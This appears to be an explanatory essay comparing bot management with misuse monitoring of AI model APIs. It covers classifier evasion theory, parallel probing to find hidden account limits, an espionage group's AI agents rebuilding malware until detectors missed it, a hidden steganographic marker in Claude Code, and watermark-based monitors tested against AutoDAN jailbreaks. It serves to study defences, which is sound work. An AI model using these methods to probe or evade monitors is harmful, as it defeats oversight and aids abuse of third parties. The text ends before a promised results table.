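# Lessons from Bot Management for Monitoring Misuse of AI Model APIs

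## What do bot management and AI misuse monitoring each try to do?

Bot management means detecting automated clients of a website or online service and deciding whether to allow, slow, challenge, deceive or block them. A client is any program that sends requests to a server, such as a web browser, and a bot is a client that runs without a person controlling it. In AI misuse monitoring, a newer field, companies that sell access to AI models search their traffic for customers who use the models to break into computers, defraud people or get help with weapons, and cut off their access. In both fields the defender faces an operator, the person or organisation behind a set of abusive clients or accounts, who can see how the last attempt went and change the next one.

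Programs reach an AI model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for sending a request to another company's server and getting an answer back. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, gives customers sample code that takes only a few lines to name the model, supply the prompt (the text sent to the model), and print the answer. Each customer opens an account and receives an API key, a long secret string that the customer's program attaches to every request. The provider bills the account the key belongs to, so anyone who copies the key can spend that account's money and act under its name. Many customers are companies that build their own products on the model, so a single key can carry requests from thousands of people who have no dealings with the provider.

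### The abuses

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, keeps a standard list of bot attacks, the *Automated Threat* index, which has 21 entries, from ad fraud to scalping. The best known is probably credential stuffing, which *OAT-008 Credential Stuffing* describes as mass login attempts. A script tries usernames and passwords stolen from one site on another, because people reuse passwords. Scraping is the bulk copying of a site's content or prices. Bot operators also register thousands of fake accounts for spam or free trials, and create fake engagement by using scripts to inflate the number of clicks, views or votes.

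The list for AI misuse is different. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sorts the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation. The fraud cases include a network of fake dating apps. In one cyber case, extortionists stole AI API keys during their break-ins, then used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

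Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Laboratories routinely do this to make cheaper versions of their own models. Distillation is illicit when a company gathers another company's outputs at scale without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese laboratories did this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Much of that traffic came through relays, also called transfer stations, which resell access to an AI model by passing customers' requests through their own pools of accounts. Those customers are often in countries that the provider does not serve. Unauthorised resale is itself an abuse, and it also helps hide other abuses because a relay mixes its customers' requests together.

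Illicit distillation closely resembles web scraping, except that the server generates the copied material on request. Fake accounts appear on both lists, in one as a product of the abuse and in the other as a means of access. Cyberattack, fraud and biological misuse least resemble web abuse, because the victim is usually a third party who never sees the traffic, and the abuser may be paying the provider in full.

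Developers also train their models to refuse such requests, but refusals can fail, which is why monitoring is needed. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that work on the model cannot remove every weakness, so companies should treat attacks on AI applications as a normal part of running them and keep logs accordingly. This is a position paper with no measurements, but its argument is consistent with what providers do.

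### One login attempt at a website

Suppose a script tries a stolen password on the login page of a shop whose site is behind Cloudflare, a network company that handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains. The request reaches a Cloudflare data centre before it reaches the shop.

There the system collects signals, which are observable facts that help to judge a client. Server-side signals come from the traffic itself, such as the network address, the way the client sets up its encrypted connection, or the timing of its requests. The defender computes them on its own machines, where the user cannot see the process. Client-side signals come from software on the user's machine. For example, Cloudflare inserts a small piece of code into the page to look for a headless browser, which a program controls without a visible window. A user can inspect that code and change what it reports. Requests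 also carry a label naming the software that sent them, but any script can forge it. In *Managing AI Bots as Part of Your Overall Bot Management Strategy*, Bromberg and Ferrusi Ross (2024) show someone posing as Anthropic's web crawler on the site of Akamai, the bot-defence vendor they work for.

The system then turns these signals into a score. Cloudflare's *Bot management* describes a scale from 1 to 99, where 1 means the request is almost certainly automated. One engine compares the request with a database of known malicious fingerprints and assigns a 1 for a firm match, or a 29 if Cloudflare is still assessing the detection. A machine-learning model that draws on traffic across Cloudflare's network produces most of the other scores. Cloudflare's *Bot scores* adds that a cookie lets the system judge a visitor's requests together, so it mistakes fewer real people for bots.

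The shop decides how to use Cloudflare's score. For example, it could write a rule that any login attempt scoring below 30 must pass a challenge (a test meant to be hard for a script). It could also block the request, allow it, or apply a rate limit, which caps the number of requests in a given time. The shop can exempt search-engine crawlers and other bots on Cloudflare's verified list. Its staff can later review the logs and report bots that got through and customers who were stopped by mistake.

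### One prompt at an AI provider

When someone sends a prompt asking for working code to break into a company's mail server, the AI provider may have checked their identity long before. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may ask for business records or a government identity document before it gives access to certain models and features, and one person can verify only one account or organisation. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar check, with a live selfie, for some uses. Neither company requires these checks for every user.

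The API key sent with a prompt ties it to an account. If the customer is a business with its own users, the request may also include what OpenAI calls a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user made by scrambling their name or email address. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require them.

Classifiers, which are models that sort input into categories, then check the text for the kinds of content that the provider forbids. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company runs several at once, each a version of Claude adapted to look for one type of harm. When a classifier flags the text, the system can add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. OpenAI sometimes holds an answer back while it runs a further check, and if the check fails, the customer receives no text. Such a delay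 does not in itself mean that the customer has broken a rule, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

So far this resembles the shop's login page, except that the system assesses the text instead of using a bot score. The later review also looks for patterns across interactions. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, scores each customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether it seems intentional. Repeated jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals) count as evidence of intent. A second AI model may then review a sample of the flagged prompts and answers, and authorised employees may step in where the automated result is too uncertain. Anthropic uses software to summarise individual interactions, then analyses the summaries to find conduct that looks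 abusive only in aggregate.

A stateful monitor stores evidence from earlier requests and uses it to judge new ones. This conflicts with zero data retention, a contract under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and answers. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company began keeping data for 30 days with its Fable 5 model because it needed to compare activity over time and across accounts. Customers in regulated industries objected, so Anthropic let them hold the stored data in their own cloud accounts.

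Enforcement tends to come in steps. Microsoft emails the customer and, except in severe or repeated cases, gives it a chance to explain or fix the problem. OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email to an organisation that repeatedly crosses a high-risk threshold, then cuts off its access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. If the customer supplies safety identifiers, OpenAI can block the individual end user instead, but it cannot currently unblock an identifier, so a mistaken block is hard to correct. The most serious cases go to investigators. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how they try to identify who is behind the activity, ban the accounts involved and use the findings to improve classifiers.

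### How often a flag is right

The arithmetic of rare events explains most of the caution behind these reviews and warnings, though that caution may look excessive toward people who ask for attack code.

Four terms are needed. The base rate is the share of all accounts that are in fact abusive. Recall is the share of abusive accounts that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate accounts that it flags wrongly. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and it follows from the other three:

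precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 (0.1%) are abusive, and its detector has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The detector flags 9,500 abusive accounts and 99,900 of the 9,990,000 legitimate ones. Only about 9% of the flags are correct, so a provider that banned every flagged account would ban more than ten legitimate accounts for each abusive one.

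Better recall would hardly raise precision, which would be only about 9% even if the detector caught every abuser. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 49%. Adding a second check also helps. If an equally accurate check with independent errors examined only the 109,400 flagged accounts, it would flag 9,025 abusers and 999 legitimate accounts, a precision of 90%. Real checks are rarely this independent, so the actual gain is smaller. For example, both checks may well flag a security researcher whose prompts resemble an attack.

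Providers publish little that would let an outsider estimate these terms. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* comes closest. Between January and June 2026, the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. These figures don't give the false positive rate, which would require the number of legitimate accounts, or the precision of the bans, because some wrongly banned people never appeal. The bans also include those for reasons that have little to do with dangerous prompts, such as being under 18 or signing up from an unsupported country.

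### Where an AI API differs from a website

Three conditions could spoil a bot-defence practice when a provider brings it to an AI API.

API traffic is automated by design, so a bot score, which mainly shows whether a program sent a request, doesn't help an AI provider detect misuse. Cloudflare advises sites that expect a lot of API traffic not to use one of its engines, which immediately gives automated requests a score of 1. Its newer tool Precursor, as The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots* reports, tracks mouse movement, scrolling and typing rhythm over a whole visit, and an API call has none of these. The difference between websites and AI APIs has narrowed, however. By Cloudflare's count, bots now make about 57% of web requests. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argues that websites get both wanted bots and unwanted humans, and should ask what a client is doing,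 as AI providers have had to do from the start.

In AI misuse monitoring, the content of a request also matters more than who sends it. The provider holds both the prompt and the answer, and for a request about attack code or pathogens, the text is often the best evidence available. A shop checking logins has to study the sender, because a correct password looks the same whether its owner or a thief types it. The text is least useful for detecting distillation. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The text is also weaker evidence when honest and criminal customers need the same thing. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that the company's safeguards may flag legitimate security research.

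Some harms from AI misuse cannot be undone. A shop attacked by bots can restore a hijacked account and delete fake reviews, and it will usually survive having its prices scraped, even though it cannot recover them. But if a model supplies a missing step in making a pathogen, the provider cannot take that knowledge back by closing the account the next day. The provider therefore has to decide whether to answer such a request before it sends any of the answer. It may have time for a second automated check, but not to wait for a human reviewer or for the account's next fifty prompts.

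## What does an adversary learn from each block?

When a provider refuses a request immediately, the adversary learns that something about the request or the account behind it caused the refusal. The adversary can then change one thing and try again. If the new attempt gets through, that change was probably what mattered. An allowed request also gives the adversary an example of what passes. A bare yes or no can at best halve the list of possible explanations, but an error message that names the broken rule reveals more.

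Honest customers need the same information. A security researcher whose account stops working cannot fix or appeal a decision unless someone tells them about it. OpenAI's warning emails help such a customer correct a mistake, but they also give an abuser about a week's notice.

### The attack and defence cycle

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes the software Facebook built against spam, fake accounts and phishing (tricking people into handing over their passwords). It divides the contest between attacker and defender into four repeating phases. During Attack, a campaign runs unnoticed. Detect starts when the defender notices the campaign and lasts until a response is ready, such as a newly trained classifier. During Defense, the response works and the campaign's operator has not yet realised it. Mutate is the time the operator then spends finding a way round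 it, after which Attack begins again.

The operator does its damage during Attack and Detect, so Facebook tried to shorten those phases and lengthen the other two. It shortened Attack by using spam reports from users and software that looks for unusual patterns. It shortened Detect by loading new classifiers without restarting the system. To lengthen Defense, Facebook hid its response. A suspected phisher could still see the phishing messages in their own account, but the intended victims could not. This also defeats canaries, the test messages an operator sends to check whether an attack still works.

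Facebook lengthened the Mutate phase, when attackers adapt to a defense, by judging campaigns on features that are hard to change. Early phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines. When Facebook filtered those, they added stray punctuation and images, which took almost no effort. Facebook then gave weight to network addresses, so the phishers had to use botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and proxies around the world, and that particular attack died out.

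Stein and colleagues also put speed ahead of accuracy. They would rather have a 2% false positive rate today, on an attack that affects 1,000 users, than 1% tomorrow, when the same attack affects 100,000. But a fast response also lets the operator learn from it sooner, unless the defender can hide it. The paper reports no measurements of how much hiding the response prolonged the Defense phase, so the cycle is best read as a description of what experienced defenders aim for.

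Some of this is harder with an AI API. Facebook's users could report spam, but the victims of AI misuse rarely see the traffic. Hiding the defender's response is also harder, because someone who asks a model for attack code receives the answer and can check whether the code runs, whereas a spammer cannot look into the victim's inbox.

### How many tests an operator needs

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how much testing an attacker needs to get past a classifier without knowing its rule. In their model, a spammer has an ideal message, and any change makes it less effective. The spammer can send any message to a test account and see whether the filter blocks it. The goal is to find a message that is nearly as effective as the best one that would pass.

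They proved a bound on the number of tests a spammer needs against a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each feature of a message (such as a word) and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The number of tests grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and the length of the numbers involved, whereas trying every combination would double the work with each added feature. When features can take any value, the spammer can get as close to the smallest possible loss as they like. When features are either present or absent and every change causes the same loss, the spammer is guaranteed to find a message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

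The spammer doesn't have to work out the whole rule to do this. In the present-or-absent case, Lowd and Meek showed that even deciding whether a given feature ever matters is NP-complete, meaning that no fast general solution is known. Finding a way past the filter that needs few changes to the message is much easier. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends the bound to a wider family of classifiers. Learning the full boundary of these classifiers can take exponentially many tests, but near-optimal evasion need not.

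When Lowd and Meek tried their approach on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, the median number of tests still ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the spammer could use. In over half of the completed runs, the message found was within 17% of the best possible for the spammer. Between 16% and 28% of runs, depending on the filter, failed at the start because the simulated spammer could not find a single feature that changed the verdict. A strict limit on tests per account would therefore have hindered at least a spammer with few accounts.

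Vorobeychik and Li (2014) proved in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that if a defender can efficiently learn a rule from examples, an attacker who sees enough of the rule's decisions can efficiently learn it too. AI providers run classifiers far more complicated than a weighted sum, but this result is a reason not to rely much on that complexity for protection. The theorem assumes a fixed rule and plenty of data. A provider that retrains often, or closes accounts before they have collected many decisions, breaks those assumptions.

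### Searching for a hidden limit

Suppose a provider adds up each account's requests every night and closes any account whose total for the day has reached a hidden limit, somewhere between 1 and 1,024. An operator with many accounts wants to keep each one just below that limit. An account that sends 512 requests will be closed if the limit is 512 or less and stay open if it is higher, so either result leaves 512 possibilities. Each further test can halve the possibilities again, so ten tests are enough to find the limit, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the provider instead cut off each account at the request that reached the limit, the operator could find the limit with one account by counting its requests.

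The search takes ten days if the provider closes accounts nightly. Waiting a week before closing each account extends it to ten weeks, because the operator needs each result to choose the next test.

An operator with more accounts can avoid most of that wait. On the same day, 31 accounts send 32 requests, 64, 96 and so on up to 992. A week later the operator sees which ones survived, and only 32 possible values are left. Another 31 tests cover those, so the search ends after two weeks. In general, testing *k* accounts at once divides the possibilities by *k* + 1 in each round. If every limit is equally likely, the cost works out as follows:

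| Accounts tested at once | Rounds | Time with a one-week delay | Accounts lost, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 weeks | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 weeks | 7.5 |
| 31 | 2 | 2 weeks | 31 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1 week | 511.5 |

Using 31 accounts instead of one saves an adversary eight weeks but uses up 26 more accounts. That is a substantial loss if each account needs a verified passport, but if accounts are cheap, the delay loses most of its benefit. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators had one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and 26 is about half a percent of that. Attackers on Facebook similarly created parallel fake accounts to get around per-account rate limits.

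Parallel testing carries its own risk. Thirty-one new accounts whose daily totals rise in even steps look strange to anyone who compares them, so the operator has to work to make them seem unrelated.

### Random limits and noisy answers

A provider could also make some of its decisions wrong on purpose. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) gives the standard result for searching with unreliable answers. If each answer is wrong with probability *p*, finding one value among *n* takes on average about

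log₂ *n* ÷ (1 − *H*(*p*)) tests, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

*H*(*p*) measures how much of each answer the noise destroys, from 0 when answers are always right to 1 when they are coin flips. For the limit between 1 and 1,024, the formula gives roughly 11 tests when 1% of answers are wrong, 19 at 10% and 53 at 25%. Noise lengthens the search without preventing it, and it harms honest customers. At 10%, the provider would close one in ten of the accounts that stayed under the limit. If it were willing to wrongly close only 1% of them, the adversary would need only about one extra test. The provider could instead err only by sparing accounts that went over the limit, but that would let more abuse through.

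Drawing a separate random limit for each account seems more promising. The chance of closure then rises gradually with activity instead of jumping from 0 to 1. An operator can still find the level at which that chance reaches, for example, 5%, and *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) shows that the number of tests still grows only with the logarithm of *n*. But the result is less useful to the operator. With a fixed limit of 500, every account can safely send 499 requests a day. If limits are spread evenly between 400 and 600, an operator willing to lose one account in twenty has to stop at about 410, even after learning the whole distribution. However, an honest customer who needs 450 requests a day now risks closure too.

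Randomising a content classifier has helped less. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, describes a classifier with random noise added to its weights. On some data sets, the noise lowered the success rate of attacks only from 80% to 65%. The classifier was still accurate, so the attacker's test queries got mostly correct answers.

Vorobeychik and Li express this as a formula for a defender who switches at random between two classifiers. The attacker's best copy is wrong at a rate of Δ × min(*p*, 1 − *p*), where Δ is how often the two classifiers disagree and *p* is how often the defender uses the first. Two classifiers that are each wrong 2% of the time can disagree on at most 4% of inputs, so the copy is wrong at most 2% of the time. To confuse the attacker more, the defender would have to use worse classifiers. In their models, the best policy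 was usually to split evenly between the classifiers when attacks are targeted and to use only the better one when attacks are indiscriminate.

The same review favors detecting the probing itself, because someone who doesn't know the rule has to send unusual inputs to find it. In one experiment with images of handwritten digits, a detector scored at least 0.97 at separating probing from normal use (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), before the attacker had learned enough to succeed. Prompts vary far more than handwritten digits, so a detector for prompts would probably score lower.

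### Probing of AI providers

Simulations suggest that AI services have the same basic problem. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), simulated attackers who learned only from whether a service allowed or blocked each request succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for attackers who used a fixed approach.

Anthropic's September 2026 report also gives evidence from real traffic. It describes a laboratory that wanted the private reasoning Claude produces before its answer, which is valuable for training other models. The laboratory ran a trial of more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and Claude's safeguards stopped the vast majority. The laboratory then built a larger campaign on the techniques that had worked.

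The defence had a high block rate in that trial, but the laboratory needed only a few successes because it could reuse each one as often as it liked, and it learned from the failures what to leave out. The trial was also not large for this kind of traffic. Its 12,000 requests would take less than six minutes at the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, which was nearly 3 million exchanges a day. A monitor that tracks only volume would probably miss a trial of this size, and there is a better chance of catching it by checking for a customer who tries thousands of different ways to get the same forbidden output.

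Operators also learn which defences to avoid altogether. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because, according to Anthropic, they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

### When the adaptation is automatic

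Facebook's approach to lengthening Mutate assumed that changing an attack takes work. An espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links to Russia used Claude to do much of that work. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents (models that carry out a series of steps with little supervision) checked whether security products had detected the group's malware. If one had, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until none detected it. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that people in such operations often acted as overseers.

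The detections in this case came from security software, not Anthropic's monitoring. So the case doesn't show an operator automatically rewriting prompts to evade an AI provider, although the loop isn't specific to malware. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden of each new detection back onto defenders, and that capable attackers could, "at least in theory", evade detections faster than defenders can produce them.

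How much this hurts a defence depends on what slows the operator down. Suppose that each new attempt in the ten-test search takes three days to prepare by hand and an hour with automation. If blocks are immediate, automation cuts the search from 30 days to ten hours. If each answer arrives a week late, it cuts the search from 100 days to a little over 70. Automation reduces the operator's working time but not a wait that the defender imposes, so delay becomes relatively more valuable as operators get faster. An experiment on Instagram tested such a delay on real operators.

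An agent can rewrite a prompt in seconds, but it cannot as easily produce another verified identity or working payment card, which its operator must buy. Features that were easy to change now take almost no effort to change, which strengthens the case for Facebook's old preference for features that are hard to change. By February 2026, Anthropic had already seen the Chinese laboratory MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release, so a rule that depends on the wording or destination of requests may not last long.

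Defenders can also use automation to build new classifiers faster, which shortens Detect. But an AI provider still has to refuse the most dangerous requests immediately, even though the operator can learn from each refusal. The provider's remaining option is to limit how many of these refusals one operator can collect across all of their accounts.

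## Does keeping detection signals secret work?

Operators who don't know what a defender looks for have to find out by testing, and how long that takes depends on what the defender hides. The defender can hide its method, such as comparing the timing of requests across accounts. It can disclose the method but hide the signals and thresholds, such as which timing patterns count and how many matches lead it to close an account. Or it can publish all of this and hide only a key, a long random number that the detector uses in its calculations.

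Cryptographers have long accepted Kerckhoffs's principle, from Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The usual argument for the principle is that fewer people have to know the key than the cipher's design, and they can replace a leaked key in a moment, while replacing the whole design is slow and expensive. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev et al., 2026) applies the principle to AI misuse.

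A cipher key is also harder to find by testing than a hidden limit. An attacker can find a limit in a few tests by halving the range of possible values each time. But a wrong guess at a good cipher's key rules out only that key, and a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

### Why bot-defence teams hide more than a key

Most detection rules have nothing like a cryptographic key, which can be replaced after a leak. Suppose a rule flags accounts that share a payment card and send requests at regular intervals. It works because abusers happen to do those things, but they could easily stop. If the defender published the rule, they would buy more cards and add random pauses. The security vendor Penligent accepts this argument in *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* (2026) and says that providers need not reveal every detection rule. Moving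 a threshold after a leak doesn't help much, because the new one still has to be near the point where abusive and honest accounts differ.

Bot-defence teams depart from Kerckhoffs's principle because they often have nothing better to keep secret. Keeping detection signals secret delays evasion, and the length of the delay depends heavily on where the defender computes the signals.

An outsider can learn about a server-side signal only from the defender's decisions, but with a client-side signal they also have the code and can run it as often as they like without alerting the defender. The defender can scramble the code, but the user's computer has to unscramble it to run it, so a patient reader can unscramble it too. The developer swyx made a similar point about prompts, the instructions that companies write for AI features in their products. After extracting some from the note-taking app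 Notion, he concluded that "Prompts are like clientside JavaScript", as Willison (2022) noted in *Reverse Prompt Engineering for Fun and (no) Profit*.

Penligent argues that people generally understand that online services score traffic privately to catch fraud, but don't expect a program on their own computer to add a hidden message to what they send.

### The Claude Code marker

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a developer's computer, where it can read and edit files and run commands. It sends requests to a Claude model, and by default those requests go straight to Anthropic. The ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL setting sends them to another address instead. Many companies use it to route requests through their own gateway, which can control spending and keep logs, and Anthropic's documentation describes this use. Customers of a relay use the same setting to reach the relay.

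In spring 2026, Anthropic added a hidden check of this setting. Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, published the code. If the setting was empty or pointed to Anthropic, Claude Code did nothing unusual. Otherwise, it made three comparisons:

- It looked for the address in a list of domains, which included large Chinese companies such as Baidu and relays with names such as claude-opus.top.
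- It searched the address for 11 keywords connected with Chinese AI companies, such as "deepseek" and "zhipu".
- It checked whether the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi.

Claude Code put the results into the system prompt, the instructions it sends to the model with the user's request. This prompt includes a line such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." The program chose among four nearly identical-looking apostrophes for "Today's", depending on whether the address matched the domain list, a keyword, both or neither. It also wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens if the computer was in one of the two Chinese time zones. Security specialists call this steganography, hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. Four apostrophes and two date formats make eight combinations, or three bits of information, which is too little to identify a person or a computer.

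The marker could help against relays. Anthropic sees a relay's account and network address instead of the customer's, but the customer's marked prompt may arrive intact. Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, notes that this requires the relay to forward the whole prompt. The relay can also read the marker, so an operator who knew about it could have removed it by rewriting one line. Outsiders have seen only the code that wrote the marker, so they don't know what Anthropic's servers did with it.

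#### Discovery and removal

Two developers made the marker public on 30 June. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026) credits a Reddit user, LegitMichel777, while Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, credits Thereallo, a web developer who was inspecting the program for privacy reasons. Neither had to break any serious protection, because Anthropic had stored the two lists in a standard text encoding and scrambled them with a single number, 91, which Schmalbach considers just enough to hide them from a casual text search. The security researcher Adnane Khan then confirmed the finding in three versions of the program, according to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* (2026).

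Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, replied on X that the marker was "an experiment we launched in March" to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He wrote that the team had since built stronger protections, had been meaning to remove the marker for a while, and would do so in the next day's release.

Reports disagree about when the marker arrived, but the released software is the firmest evidence. Schmalbach found an ordinary date line in version 2.1.90 and the marker in version 2.1.91, which The Decoder dates to 2 April and Agentpedia to around 3 April. Agentpedia also says that no source quotes Anthropic calling the marker a March experiment, but The Decoder quotes Shihipar saying so. Perhaps the team began the work in March, or Shihipar was a few days out. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026)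 suggests that the US government's restrictions of 12 June on foreign access to Anthropic's models may have prompted the marker, which cannot be right because public releases had contained it since 2 April.

The removal date is less certain. Outsiders confirmed the marker in version 2.1.196, the current release on 30 June. Agentpedia reports that version 2.1.197, released in the early hours of 1 July, removed it. Version 2.1.198 probably fits Shihipar's promise better, because Anthropic released it on the evening of 1 July. By then it was 2 July in Beijing, the removal date that the Chinese technology site IT之家 gives in *Anthropic回应Claude Code暗藏代码检测中国用户* (2026). Anthropic's release notes for *v2.1.198* list more than 30 changes but don't mention the marker. Penligent found no statement from Anthropic naming the exact version.

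#### The objection and the defence

Thereallo thought it reasonable for Anthropic to look for resellers and did not call the marker malicious, but objected to hiding the check in a tool that can read a developer's files and run commands, which "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". Anthropic could have sent the same information in a documented field and mentioned it in the release notes. Penligent adds that companies with their own gateways had followed Anthropic's documentation, and the program classified them for doing so. Their security staff could not control data they didn't know the program was sending.

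The marker also cost Anthropic some trust in China, where many developers use its models even though it does not officially offer them there. According to Belanger, an Alibaba memo cited "back-door risks" when it put Claude Code on a list of high-risk software. *Alibaba to ban Claude Code in workplace over alleged backdoor risks* (Baptista and Pan, 2026) reports that the ban was to start on 10 July. "Backdoor" is an overstatement, because Penligent found no evidence that the marker let anyone run commands, copy files or steal passwords. Alibaba was also in a dispute with Anthropic. A week and a half earlier, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) had reported that Anthropic blamed Alibaba for 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

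That campaign is one argument in Anthropic's favour, because it shows how much unauthorised use the company was trying to find. The marker also carried very little information and didn't affect people who connected directly. Because Claude Code did the matching on the user's machine, Anthropic didn't need to collect the addresses of companies' private gateways. If Anthropic had announced the marker, relays would have removed it immediately.

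This last argument is sound only while the marker stays secret, and Anthropic had good reason to expect that it wouldn't for long. On 30 March, a packaging mistake in version 2.1.88 exposed more than 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. *Inside Claude Code* reports that developers had copied the project more than 40,000 times before Anthropic took it down. Anthropic shipped the marker three days later, when many people had a readable copy to compare with new versions. Outsiders still took almost three months to publish the marker, though a relay operator could have found it earlier and kept quiet.

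Thereallo lists four ways around the marker: using a different domain name, changing the time zone, modifying the program, and running it inside another program that changes its output. Thereallo argues that any serious adversary can use them, so the marker mostly punishes ordinary developers with unusual set-ups. That is certainly true of a marker that everyone knows about. But before 30 June, relay operators who hadn't read the code had no reason to take any of these steps, so the marker may well have worked for a time.

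No published figures settle this question. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba ran from 22 April to 5 June, entirely while the marker was active. That doesn't prove the marker failed, because people who collect model outputs in bulk don't need Claude Code to do it, and Anthropic may have used the marker to find some of the accounts.

The discovery also exposed the list of 147 domains. Anyone could now decode it, so each relay could check whether Anthropic knew about it. Anthropic could have kept the list private on its own servers by having Claude Code send the gateway's address openly. However, Anthropic would then have learned more about honest companies, and a relay could still have falsified the address.

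### A detector with a secret key

Aremu and colleagues tried to give misuse monitoring a secret key, which most bot-defence rules lack. They start from a weakness in guard models, the classifiers that label a model's prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. The most widely used guard models are free to download, so an attacker can run a copy privately, try jailbreaks until some pass, and send only those to the provider, which never sees the failed attempts.

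Their method, activation watermarking, builds the detector into the model that writes the answers. A language model works through text in tokens (words or pieces of words). At each of its layers, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. The provider then takes three steps:

1. It uses the secret key to pick a random direction, *w*, at a chosen layer of the model.
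2. It fine-tunes the model, meaning that it trains it a little further, on examples of harmful and harmless answers. The training turns the activations toward *w* in harmful answers and away from *w* in harmless ones.
3. When the model answers a customer, the provider measures how closely the activations point along *w*. If the average is above a threshold, it flags the answer.

The measure is cosine similarity. For an activation *h*ₜ at token *t*,

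*c*ₜ = (*h*ₜ · *w*) ÷ (‖*h*ₜ‖ ‖*w*‖)

This is 1 when the two arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The fine-tuning then minimises a loss, a number that is lower when the model does more of what the provider wants:

- for a harmful answer, the sum over tokens of KLₜ − λ *r*ₜ *c*ₜ
- for a harmless answer, the sum over tokens of KLₜ + λ *r*ₜ *c*ₜ

KLₜ measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model, so penalizing it limits how much training changes what the model writes. The second term rewards a high *c*ₜ in harmful answers and a low one in harmless answers, and λ sets the strength of that reward. The weight *r*ₜ rises from 0 to 1 over the answer, because harmful text tends to become more explicit as it goes on. In harmful examples, the sum starts where the harmful content starts.

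To judge a new answer, the provider averages *c*ₜ over all the answer's tokens, again giving later ones more weight. It sets the threshold so that only 1% of the harmless answers in a separate set exceed it. The test takes little extra compute because the model already computes the activations, whereas a guard model has to process the text again.

The key helps because two random directions in so many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. An attacker who knows the entire method can build the same kind of detector with a different key and learn to avoid it, but most of what they learn won't work against the provider's detector. A provider can also use a separate direction for each rule it wants to monitor. In a test with 20 fictional people whose secrets the model had memorised, this correctly identified whose secret an answer revealed in 80% of cases, compared with 5% for guessing.

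#### How often attackers got through

Aremu and colleagues compared their method with two guard models, LlamaGuard and Qwen3Guard, and with ActProbe, which also reads activations but has no key. They trained ActProbe on the same data and layers as their own detector, so the difference between the two comes mostly from the key. The attacks came from AutoDAN, a program that mutates and recombines jailbreak prompts and keeps the most successful. In the ordinary version, prompts only had to produce harmful answers. In the adaptive version, they also had to get past a stand-in detector that the attacker controlled. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each monitor missed at a 1% false positive rate.

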